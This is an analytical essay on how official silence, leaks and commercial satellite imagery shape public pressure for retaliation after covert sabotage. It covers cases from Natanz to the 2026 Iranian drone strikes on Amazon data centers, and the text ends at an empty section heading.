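In all three cases, the strongest public evidence about the attacker came from people in government rather than from images. Outsiders learned who was responsible fastest in the case with far less visible damage than the 2020 explosion at Natanz, because officials talked. If the United States and China both wanted to hide an attack, their officials would be under orders to say nothing. Outsiders would then have to rely on the physical evidence, which did not settle the matter even after the 2020 explosion.

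Orders to keep quiet don't always prevent leaks. *Iran threatens revenge on 'the Zionists' for Natanz blackout* (Itzkovitch, Pachter and Kahana, 2021) reports that after the 2021 blackout, an Israeli cabinet member complained that leaks were hurting Israel and said its policy should be ambiguity. But a leak from an unnamed official is hard to check, and the official may want to claim credit for an attack or shift the blame for it. If an American newspaper printed such a leak about a burned data center, readers would have to decide whether to believe the official.

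### Suspicion without evidence

People suspect an attack before they have proof. The Natanz explosion of 2020 was one of about 20 fires, explosions and industrial accidents in Iran that The Iran Primer lists for that summer and fall. They hit power stations, petrochemical plants, a missile factory, a port and a clinic, where 19 people died. By July 2, Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli analyst, had said the series felt like "more than a coincidence". Iran's government blamed most of the incidents other than Natanz on gas leaks or mechanical failures. Israel's defense minister, Benny Gantz, said that "not every incident that unfolds in Iran is connected to us", which did not rule out Israeli involvement in some of them.

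Iran said that a blast near Tehran on June 26 was a gas leak at the Parchin military base, but satellite images showed a scorched hillside some distance away, near the Khojir missile plant. The government had given the wrong location, probably deliberately. This did not establish what caused the blast, because gas could also have leaked at the missile plant.

Something similar happened in the United States between November 11 and 17, 2026, with computer failures instead of fires. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the sequence for the Associated Press:

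- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world.
- On November 13, a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
- On November 16, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble making payments and United Airlines delayed flights.
- On November 17, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems.

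The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Most also gave specific causes. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The aviation failure involved a newly installed router, and Chase cited a software bug.

Many people were not convinced that the outages were all coincidence. Senator Josh Hawley said that if they were, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", and the activist Laura Loomer accused the country's leaders of hiding a coordinated attack. Neither offered evidence, a point Matthews (2026) makes about Loomer in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that there was "zero evidence" of a connection.

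*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the monitoring firm PeakMetrics estimated that suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. That share is weak evidence of manipulation, because suspected bots also wrote many of the other posts. For an outage at the software company Workday, they wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts and 27 percent of the rest. Most of the suspicion seems to have come from real people, and it grew when explanations were slow to arrive. During Microsoft's outage, speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day, and by then almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation.

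Outages can also share a cause that isn't an attack. Many organizations were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI had found, and patches sometimes break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on such a patch. The week had the most outages of any in the past year on the tracking site Downdetector, but Sabin notes that the longer record has comparable periods.

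Real attacks also took place that month, but they were much harder for the public to see than the outages, which apparently weren't attacks. On November 16, researchers found that hackers had inserted malicious code into scripts associated with 178 organizations through Optimizely, a software supplier. The Associated Press also reported a breach of an unclassified CIA system. No evidence connects the Optimizely attack to the outages, and its code was designed to steal card details and cryptocurrency, which works best if nobody notices.

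### How much a cluster proves

Hawley's reasoning has some merit because a cluster of failures is evidence of sabotage, though weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of data center fires are sabotage, and that a sabotage fire is ten times as likely as an accidental one to be part of a cluster, since a saboteur may well attack several sites. Nobody knows the true figures.

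Out of 1,000 fires, 50 would be sabotage and 950 would be accidents. If 40 percent of the sabotage fires and 4 percent of the accidental ones belonged to clusters, the clusters would contain 20 sabotage fires and 38 accidental ones. The chance that a fire in a cluster was sabotage would then be 20 in 58, or about 34 percent. The same calculation in general form is:

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

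The cluster makes sabotage almost seven times as probable, but roughly two in three of these fires would still be accidents. To raise the probability of sabotage from 34 percent to 95 percent, an investigator would need further evidence that is about 36 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident. Explosive residue might be strong enough, but a picture of a burned roof would not be, because roofs burn in both cases.

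Even if investigators were nearly certain that the fire was sabotage, they would still have to work out who was responsible. If there were a 34 percent chance that the fire was sabotage, and a 70 percent chance that any sabotage was the work of a particular rival state rather than a criminal, an angry employee or some other country, the chance that this rival had caused the fire would be 0.34 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

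The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If 1 percent of fires were sabotage, the same cluster would raise the chance to only 9 percent, but if 20 percent were, it would raise it to 71 percent. People who already expect sabotage, as MAIM's supporters do, would start from a higher figure and could feel almost sure after the same fires. Iran's 2020 record is an unreliable source for the starting figure. The government officially called one of about 20 incidents sabotage, or 5 percent, but that counts only what Iran chose to admit, among incidents that drew attention because they looked suspicious.

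The factor of ten may also be too high, because accidents cluster too. A heat wave strains many cooling systems at once, and a bad batch of batteries goes to many buildings. Some clusters happen by chance. If accidental fires happened independently at an average of one a month, about 8 percent of months would have three or more, and the chance of at least one such month in a year would be about 63 percent. Reporters also look harder for a second fire after the first has made news.

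An official denial barely changes the estimated chance of sabotage. If a government would always deny an attack that had not happened, and would deny a real one 90 percent of the time to keep it secret, its denial would lower the estimate from 34 percent to 32. Rubio's statement that there was "zero evidence" was therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already suspected a cover-up. A company's account of a particular faulty router should be much stronger evidence, because engineers may be able to check it and investors could sue if it was false.

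### What doubt does for governments

Such doubt helps two governments that want to keep an attack quiet, because hawks have no proven culprit to punish. Iran took advantage of it in 2020. On the day of the explosion, its state news agency published a commentary saying that Iran had tried to avoid "intensifying crises" but warning that this might have to change. The government did not officially call the explosion sabotage for more than seven weeks.

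Iran's foreign ministry named Israel one day after the 2021 blackout at Natanz, when officials and Israeli media were openly crediting Israel with the attack. This fits the idea that governments can stay silent when the culprit is in doubt, but it can't prove it. The blackout was the second attack on Natanz in a year and came months after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, which could also explain the quick accusation. Some doubt remained useful even then. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif's letter to the United Nations, which The Iran Primer reproduces, all but accused Israel but said that Iran was "refraining from any final judgement as to the culprit" while it investigated.

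The same doubt is dangerous when there was no attack. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbor. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire inside the ship was the more probable cause. The war already had other causes, but the explosion let people who wanted war blame Spain, which could not disprove the charge.

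A government accused over an accidental fire at a data center would have the same difficulty, because a guilty government would also deny involvement. The victim's government could help by publishing evidence of the accident, such as maintenance records or pictures of the failed equipment. But the owner might not want competitors to see this evidence, and a military customer might forbid its release.

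Governments are less likely to be fooled than their citizens, since investigators can walk through the building and officials can ask the rival privately. They would probably learn the truth about a fire within weeks, but they might never be sure about a failed training run, because ordinary faults interrupt large runs so often.

After a single incident without deaths, doubt about the cause probably does more to keep the peace than to threaten it, because it gives a leader who wants to wait a good excuse. The balance shifts as incidents accumulate, because each new fire makes an accident less believable as the explanation, even for the fires that really were accidents. An innocent government under suspicion could not calm the situation by ending the fires, as a guilty one could.

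## Whether publicity forces leaders to respond

Once outsiders have shown the public an attack and identified the attacker, a leader can no longer say that the facts are unclear. Carson's theory predicts that hawks will then demand revenge and the leader will struggle to refuse. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction in surveys, and a few recent crises show how governments responded after a strike became public.

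### What satellite pictures do to opinion

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, tested whether commercial satellite images change what people think of their leaders. They ran two experiments with 2,067 Americans in January 2020. In the first, respondents read that the president had announced that a rival country was speeding up its nuclear weapons program and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. They then read that the CIA, Planet or the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had released images of the rival's facilities, which confirmed the president's claims for some respondents and contradicted them for others. The second experiment concerned activities that no government had yet mentioned, and the researchers expected support for more assertive policies to rise when a private company revealed them.

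The commercial images shifted opinion, strengthening the effect of government statements they agreed with and weakening the effect of those they contradicted. They did so even though respondents thought private companies less capable than American intelligence agencies (3.29 against 3.77 on a five-point scale), according to Lin-Greenberg's lecture slides. But respondents also thought the companies less politicized (2.89 against 3.16 on a four-point scale). The public could therefore believe a satellite company over a president who blamed a data center fire on a battery.

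These results are better evidence of whether people believe their leaders than of whether they want revenge. In the experiment on the president's claims, the rival had a weapons program but had not attacked anyone. Lin-Greenberg lists demands for "more hawkish actions" among the likely consequences of private disclosure. That may be right, but someone who wants a firmer policy towards a missile program won't necessarily want to bomb a country that burned down a data hall. Like most survey experiments, this one measured opinions just after people read a short story, before any politician had tried to change their minds.

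Outside the survey, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos have described cases in which private images put pressure on governments. In 2021, independent researchers using Planet's images found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos wrote in Good Authority that American intelligence had probably known about the silos for a long time, and that the US government may have kept quiet partly to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China. The immediate official response to the images was a tweet from the US military's Strategic Command that all but confirmed the discovery. The war in Ukraine was a stronger test. *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (CNAS, 2022), by the same two researchers, argues that commercial images helped build public support for Ukraine. Western governments sent weapons but did not join the fighting.

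### When an attacker denies the obvious

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) had Americans read an invented news story in which warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Independent observers in the story said the warships looked Iranian. Some respondents then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied involvement. Everyone rated four possible responses (public condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and invasion), and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

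Among 954 people surveyed in September 2022, the denial lowered the average score by nearly 14 points. Support for an airstrike fell by 22 percent and support for war by 19 percent. Bloch and McManus estimate that doubt about who was responsible accounted for 32 percent of the overall drop. Less worry about the country's reputation accounted for 22 percent, and a weaker sense of insult for 10 percent. When a second sample read the same story with Qatar as the attacker, the denial's effect was about 50 percent larger, probably because people found the denial easier to believe.

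A third experiment, in July 2023, gave 492 people much stronger evidence against Iran. Sailors had identified the ships, the US government had released satellite images showing that they came from Iran, and other governments and journalists had found evidence that Iran's leaders gave the order. The denial's effect was under 3.5 points, less than a quarter of its earlier size, and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

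These results fit both the exposure argument and the argument for silence, depending on who provides the evidence. In the first experiment, it came only from outside observers, roughly as would happen if a satellite company and some journalists exposed an attack that both governments wanted to hide. A denial worked quite well in that case. In the third, the victim's government also provided evidence, which two colluding governments would never allow. The experiment can't separate the effect of the government's evidence from that of the other new evidence, but it suggests that leaders could keep some control over the public's reaction by refusing to confirm what outsiders had found.

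The drop is large enough to change the decision in the earlier model of silence. If a government avoids 70 percent of the escalation cost by denying an attack after weak evidence comes out, and strong evidence removes three quarters of that saving, then the share it still saves, s, falls from 0.7 to 0.175. With the model's other values unchanged (L at 100 and C at 60), silence was the better choice even if exposure was certain, but is now better only if the chance of exposure is below about 70 percent. Survey opinion is only a rough stand-in for the risk of escalation, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

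Other evidence gives less reason to think that denials calm the public. In an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon about an explosion at a NATO base, which Bloch and McManus cite, American support for an airstrike or war did not differ significantly between cases where Russia claimed responsibility and cases where it denied it. Bloch and McManus compared only flat denials with open claims. They did not test silence, which they expected to calm people less than a denial because people may take it as an admission. The American president never hid the attack in their scenario, so their experiment can't show how voters would react to learning that their own government had kept quiet.

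### Doubt, damage and the wish to retaliate

Doubt about the attacker has a similar effect after cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which Ryan Shandler and colleagues asked 2,025 people to choose between invented cases. For example, American intelligence might be 70 percent certain that China was behind one attack and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was behind another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. It also depended on the suspected country and the respondent's political party, according to the resulting article, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024). Support would probably be lower still after a data center fire that could easily have been an accident.

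The amount of damage an attack does seems to affect public support for retaliation less than one might expect. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, how certain the attribution was and when it came. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and the largest influence on it was how covert the attack was, meaning the certainty and timing of the attribution. If that holds outside a survey, a government can't count on the public to ignore a small attack.

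Yet after hackers got into American government networks through the software company SolarWinds in 2020, the same two researchers found Americans highly skeptical about retaliating. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* contrasts this with surveys about physical attacks, in which Americans are usually quick to support retaliation. The SolarWinds hackers stole information but caused no physical damage. Voters would probably see a spoiled training run as more like that hack than like a bombing, although the loss might be far larger.

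Military officers may react differently. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. In different versions, the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor, and the attack was either armed or digital. When the attacker was Iran's army, 27 percent of the cadets wanted a physical strike on Iran. Only 7 percent wanted one when the attacker was the group Iran sponsored, even though 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong.

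The same study found that 40.7 percent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. The scoring explains part of that gap, because it counted a physical response to a cyberattack as escalation and left less room to escalate after an armed attack. To check this, Sukin and Hedgecock calculated what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 percent escalated, compared with 43 percent by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent did, compared with 29 percent by chance. The scoring therefore doesn't explain the whole gap. About a third of the cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which suggests that cyber sabotage may lead to more than cyber retaliation. However, the cyberattack in the scenario caused casualties, which an attack that ruined an AI model would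 not.

### Balakot, 2019

Surveys can't show what leaders do when they have to choose. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammad claimed the attack. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was about to face an election. On February 26, Indian jets bombed a site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. India said the jets had hit a Jaish-e-Mohammad training camp and killed many militants.

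Pakistan said that the Indian planes had dropped four bombs in a hurry as they fled. Its military spokesperson added, according to The Wire, that Google Earth would show no building at the site. A religious school run by the group stood close by, though there may have been no building where the bombs fell. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* compared Planet images from February 25 and 27 and found impacts only among the trees. Liu's *Beyond Posturing and Rhetoric* used a photograph released by the Pakistani military to conclude that the bombs had probably hit the hillside next to the camp.

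The best-known picture came later, when Reuters reported in early March on a Planet image taken on March 4, six days after the strike. It showed details as small as 72 centimeters, and at least six of the school's buildings were still standing (The Japan Times, 2019). Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019) noted that the Indian government had produced no evidence that it had destroyed a camp or killed anyone. Vinayak Bhat, a former image analyst for the Indian army, did see signs of damage, namely four dark spots on a roof and some burned earth, though Firstpost reports that he also thought the damage might be less than the government had suggested. On March 12, two weeks after the strike, ISAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore, wrote that it was still unclear what the bombs had hit.

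The fighting was over by the time Reuters published the image. On February 27, the day after the Indian strike, Pakistan carried out air strikes and shot down an Indian jet (it claimed two, but India admitted losing only one). Pakistan captured the pilot and sent him home about 48 hours later. The Stimson Center, a research organization in Washington, credits the pilot's return and quiet international mediation with calming the crisis. Both governments then claimed victory.

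The satellite images therefore can't have caused the reprisal or the end of the fighting. Pakistan retaliated after a strike that had apparently hit only trees, and after telling its public so. Pakistan's leaders could not ignore India's announcement that it had attacked Pakistani territory. This supports the view that acknowledging an attack is more dangerous than having it exposed, though Pakistan had itself announced the raid and wanted to show that it could respond to one.

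The lack of damage may still have helped to keep the reprisal small. Pakistan had no deaths to avenge, and its government could say that it had come out ahead. A picture of an intact roof can reassure the attacked country's public even as it embarrasses the attacker. In India, the embarrassment seems to have done Modi little harm. *Private Eyes in the Sky* suggests that a leader whom commercial images contradict would lose some support, but Modi's party won a larger majority that May. Many things decide an election, and voters may have cared more that India had retaliated than about what it had hit.

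India and Pakistan had both claimed victory, but that did not make their next crisis safer. The Stimson Center points out that the claims implied the two countries had learned different lessons. After another terrorist attack in April 2025, India struck Pakistan again on May 7. The four days of fighting that followed were their most serious military crisis in decades, according to the center's *Four Days in May*, and both sides again declared victory.

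### Isfahan, 2024

Israel attacked Iranian targets twice in April 2024 without officially claiming either strike. The first, an air strike on April 1, destroyed part of Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus and killed two generals and several other members of the Revolutionary Guards. Pictures of the collapsed building were public within hours, and Iran blamed Israel immediately. On the night of April 13, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first open attack on Israel from Iranian territory.

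Israel struck back on April 19 near the Iranian city of Isfahan. American officials told reporters the same day that Israel was responsible. Planet images taken three days later showed burn marks around an air-defense radar at the city's air base, so outsiders soon had evidence of who had attacked and what was damaged. The Israeli government stayed silent. Iranian state media reported that air defenses had shot down a few small drones, and Iran's foreign minister compared them to children's toys. Iran did not retaliate, although it had warned five days earlier that it would respond much more severely to any further Israeli attack.

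The Damascus and Isfahan strikes involved the same two governments in the same month, and Israel was officially silent about both. Iran retaliated for Damascus despite that silence, so the silence can't fully explain its restraint after Isfahan. The Damascus strike killed generals, which was harder to dismiss than the damage to a radar at Isfahan. Iran had also already shown that it could strike back, and on the night of its own attack its mission to the United Nations had said that the matter could be considered closed. Iran wanted to stop, and stopping was easier because the Isfahan strike had killed nobody and Israel would not discuss it.

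That option remained despite the images. They contradicted Iran's account, but they reached foreign newspapers faster than they reached most Iranians, and only specialists would recognize the damage they showed as important. Ordinary people would understand a burned data hall much more easily.

### The Venezuelan dock, 2025

In December 2025 the United States struck a dock on the Venezuelan coast during its campaign against drug smuggling. The first disclosure came from President Trump, not from satellite imagery. He mentioned in a radio interview on December 26 that the United States had knocked out a large facility two nights earlier. Three days later he told reporters about an explosion at a dock where smugglers loaded boats, and news organizations reported that the CIA had carried out the strike with a drone.

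In an interview broadcast on January 1, Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, neither confirmed nor denied the attack and said that it might be something to discuss in a few days. He also offered to negotiate with Washington. American forces captured him on January 3.

After a covert strike, the attacker normally has more reason than the victim to keep quiet, but here Trump boasted about the strike and Maduro would not discuss it. According to the argument for official silence, Trump's public boast should have left Maduro little choice but to respond. He ignored it, very probably because he had no hope of winning a fight with the American forces gathered off his coast. A victim's restraint can keep a conflict from growing only if the attacker also wants it to stay small, and the American government was about to do something much bigger.

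### Why these governments held back

The table sets out the four strikes in order.

| Strike | What the public saw, and when | What the attacker said | What the attacked government said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balakot, February 26, 2019 | Impacts among trees, imaged a day later; standing buildings, imaged after six days | India announced the strike and claimed many militants dead | Pakistan said the bombs had missed | Pakistani air strikes the next day, then a quick end |
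| Damascus, April 1, 2024 | A collapsed building, within hours | Israel made no official claim | Iran blamed Israel at once | More than 300 Iranian drones and missiles |
| Isfahan, April 19, 2024 | Burn marks around a radar, imaged after three days | Israel stayed silent | Iran said it had shot down small drones | No Iranian reprisal |
| Venezuelan dock, December 2025 | Trump's own remarks, within days | Trump announced it | Maduro would not confirm or deny it | No Venezuelan reprisal; American forces captured Maduro |

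The public knew about all four strikes within days, but only some led to reprisals, so publicity alone doesn't explain which ones did. Several other explanations fit at least some of the cases. Pakistan and Iran retaliated when the attacker had claimed the strike or when senior officers had died. Iran did not retaliate when a strike did little visible damage and the attacker said nothing about it. Venezuela was too weak to fight. Four cases are too few to show how much each explanation mattered.

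Leaders may show restraint largely because they already want to stop fighting. The analyst Nathan Ruser, writing about Balakot, argued that Modi balanced the demand for a strong response against the risk of a costly war by talking tough while implicitly assuring Pakistan that the strike was limited. Ruser thought both sides were looking for a way out. If so, the ambiguous pictures and contradictory statements made it easier for them to avoid escalation, as they already wanted to do. Leaders who want a war could use the same pictures to justify one.

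Bloch and McManus point out that leaders are most likely to deny an attack when they expect denial to work, which makes denials look more effective than they are. Israel had reason to think silence would work after Isfahan, because Iran had signaled that it was finished. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning denials at random, and in them, denial still reduces demand for escalation when the evidence is moderate. Together, the surveys and the crises make it fairly likely that official silence lowers the pressure on leaders, though by less than the successful cases suggest.

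None of these cases involved the kind of joint secrecy that would follow an attack on a rival's AI project. Iran told its people about the Isfahan incident and then made light of it. Two governments facing a photographed attack may be more likely to do something similar than to stay completely silent. They would admit that something had happened and tacitly agree to treat it as minor.

### How a data center would differ

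Billions of dollars in damage would be hard to call minor. But if *Responding to uncertainty* is right about scale, voters would care less about the cost than about whether they knew who was responsible. The cost would matter more to the company, its investors and officials who thought the country was falling behind in AI.

Deaths may affect the public's reaction more than financial losses do. An attack on a data hall at night could destroy thousands of chips and kill nobody, because few people work inside. Its casualties would be similar to Isfahan's, but it would cost more than any of the four strikes, and no past crisis shows which would matter more to the public. A president who wanted to delay a response could truthfully say that nobody had been hurt.

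The public may also see a data center as a company's property rather than as part of the country. The oil tankers in Bloch and McManus's story were also commercial, and the researchers chose them because they expected the attack to make some people favor escalation without making that response certain. Many Americans would probably feel more strongly about a bombing in Texas than about an attack on a tanker in the Gulf, whoever owned the building. But people who live near data centers often resent their noise, pollution and use of power, and others fear what AI will do to their jobs, so some of them might not want to risk a war over one. An attacker could try to exploit this by presenting the sabotage as a blow against a dangerous technology rather than against the American people. Nobody appears to have tested this in a survey, although it would be easy to do by replacing the tankers in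 the story with a data center.

Private ownership could also make it easier or harder for a president to keep an attack on a data center quiet. The air base at Isfahan belonged to the state, which could decide what to say about it, but the owner of an American data center has its own interests. A company that wants the government to pay for the damage or protect its other sites has a reason to name the attacker and press for a response. A company worried that customers will doubt its reliability may prefer to blame faulty equipment.

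The attacker's strength would matter too. Bloch and McManus used attackers much weaker than the United States, and they warn that a denial may have less effect when the attacker is stronger, because people may think escalation too costly whatever the attacker says. Fear of war with China could therefore deter Americans from escalating even if Beijing admitted the attack, as weakness deterred Maduro. That would make publicity less dangerous than Carson's theory implies.

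American distrust of institutions could make a Chinese denial more effective. Bloch and McManus argue that denials should work best where people doubt their own government and media, and they expect political polarization to make this worse. If a satellite company, a newspaper and an unnamed official all blamed Beijing for a fire in Ohio, many Americans might believe none of them.

### Autocracies

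The governments that played down attacks in these cases, Iran's and Venezuela's, faced neither a free press nor fair elections. The same was true of Syria's after Al Kibar, so these cases are little evidence of how elected governments would respond. Pakistan, which had a more outspoken opposition and press than Iran or Venezuela, retaliated within a day, though its army rather than its voters probably made that decision.

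Publicity can put some pressure on autocrats too. Bloch and McManus think their findings apply best to democracies, but they also expect the fear of losing face and the sense of insult to affect political elites, including those in autocracies. Generals and party officials know about an attack before any satellite image comes out, so they learn little from its exposure. Exposure can still change their position, because a humiliation reported in foreign newspapers is harder to tolerate than a private one.

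Autocrats can also decide how much anger the public expresses. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists, Beijing let crowds besiege the American embassy for several days and then ended the protests. A government that has encouraged such anger may find it awkward to accept an apology quickly. If the United States sabotaged a data center in China, Beijing could hide the attack or publicize it to win support at home. Outside images would matter more if Beijing publicized the attack, because independent pictures of the ruins would help persuade foreigners that the accusation was true.

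This freedom makes an autocracy's silence harder for its rival to interpret. When an elected leader ignores calls for revenge, the rival can see that restraint hurts the leader politically and may take it as a sincere wish to avoid war. A government that controls its newspapers risks less political harm by staying quiet. If Beijing did not respond to a strike on a Chinese data center, Washington would therefore learn less from its silence than Beijing could learn from American silence after a similar strike.

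## What happened when data centers were bombed in 2026

Between March and July 2026, Iran repeatedly struck data centers in the Gulf that belonged to Amazon or housed its equipment. These were the first physical attacks on the public cloud, the computers that a company rents out to many customers, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The data centers ran banking, payment and food-delivery services for the region, unlike the giant training campuses that MAIM's supporters have in mind. The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, in part to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude. It did not disclose whether the March strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

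Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which AWS keeps physically apart so that a fire in one should not stop the others. Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain regions, which had three zones each. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026).

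### The first strikes

On March 1, the second day of the war, AWS customers in the UAE and Bahrain began reporting outages. Amazon said on its status page that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, causing sparks and a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power. Around 60 services went down. Amazon would not confirm that Iran was responsible and referred reporters to the status page, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Oman Observer's *Amazon cloud unit flags issues at Bahrain, UAE data centers* (2026) reported that the Bahrain region also had connectivity problems by the next morning.

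Amazon changed its account at 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on March 2, nearly 36 hours after the first impact. It said drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and a drone strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) called this a significant departure from the earlier talk of falling objects. Amazon blamed "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East" without naming Iran, but most readers would have understood whose drones they were, because the Emirati military had already counted more than 540 Iranian drones.

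RUSI puts the UAE strikes before sunrise on March 1, but Amazon's time of 4:30 a.m. Pacific is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Someone may have read the Pacific time as local. Satellite images support the later time. SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026) compared three-meter-resolution images from March 1 and March 2 and found a change to the roof of an AWS data center in the UAE's Khalifa Industrial Zone. Satellites of this kind usually photograph the Gulf in the morning, and SynMax gives 10:42 a.m. local time for one of its other images. If drones had hit the building before dawn, the March 1 image would probably have shown the damage.

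SynMax checked a selection of data centers in both countries and found changes at only this one, although Amazon said three sites were damaged. SynMax did not list the others it checked, so its analysts may have missed the damage at the other two sites or never looked at them. They could easily have missed it, because the drone in Bahrain landed near the site and some of the harm Amazon described, such as power loss and water damage from firefighting, would leave little mark on a roof. SynMax warned that some damage might be too small to show in its images.

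SynMax looked at the building only after receiving reports of an incident, so it did not discover the strike. It published its comparison on March 3, three days before Planet began delaying its images of the Gulf. Amazon had confirmed the attack by then. The images provided an independent check and showed the location of one damaged building.

The Revolutionary Guards later claimed responsibility and, according to RUSI, told Iranian state media that the attacks were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings hosted any such work, and sees the strikes mostly as a message to everyone who supported American military capabilities. The strikes also hurt the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, which gave their governments a reason to say little about the damage.

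### The second round and the slow news about recovery

eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* describes how drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. On March 31 the Guards threatened to attack American technology companies in the region and named 18 firms as targets. A fire broke out in Bahrain the next day.

This time the host government, not the company, spoke first. Bahrain's Interior Ministry posted that civil defense crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company as a result of the Iranian aggression", according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Fire breaks out at company facility in Bahrain after Iranian attack* (2026). The post did not name the company. By contrast, Amazon's statement in March had identified its own buildings but had not mentioned Iran.

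Within hours, local media reported that missiles had hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecommunications company, in Hamala (Kanchwala, 2026, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*). The building also housed Amazon equipment. By April 2, the Financial Times had cited a person familiar with the situation who said the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*).

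The Guards did not claim the attack until April 2. In a statement quoted in RSOE EDIS's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026), they said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud computing center as a "first practical warning" and that Amazon had said it was leaving the region. Amazon had only been advising its customers to move their work elsewhere, so the Guards were presenting that advice as proof of success.

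The Guards also said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Dubai Media Office called that report false, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Neither statement proves much, because Dubai had its reputation to protect and the Guards wanted to look effective. An independent satellite image might have shown whether the building was damaged, but by April American companies were withholding new images.

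A leaked internal memo provided the best evidence of how badly the strikes had hurt Amazon, and overhead images could not have shown which availability zones still worked. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026), published on April 3, quoted the memo as saying that one zone in each region was "hard down" and that others were impaired but functioning. Managers had told staff to give both regions low priority, and the company had no date for their return.

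Amazon repeatedly lengthened its public recovery estimates for the UAE zone that was hit first. It initially expected to restore connectivity in several hours, then in at least a day, and by the evening of March 2 it warned of a prolonged recovery. On April 30 it said restoring the two regions would take several months, and it suspended billing in both, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Amazon did not immediately answer when Reuters asked that day whether drones had hit the sites or landed nearby, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

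On September 15, 198 days after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in that UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The region's backup design could not withstand damage across several zones. Amazon was still trying to recover what data it could from the other two UAE zones, where it was replacing damaged equipment. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already restored their data from backups or copied it elsewhere, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

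The public knew about the fire on the first day but did not learn for more than six months that the data were gone. Amazon may not have known much sooner. It said it reached its conclusion about the UAE zone after "a thorough assessment", and engineers can't assess burned and flooded computers during drone attacks.

### The July strikes

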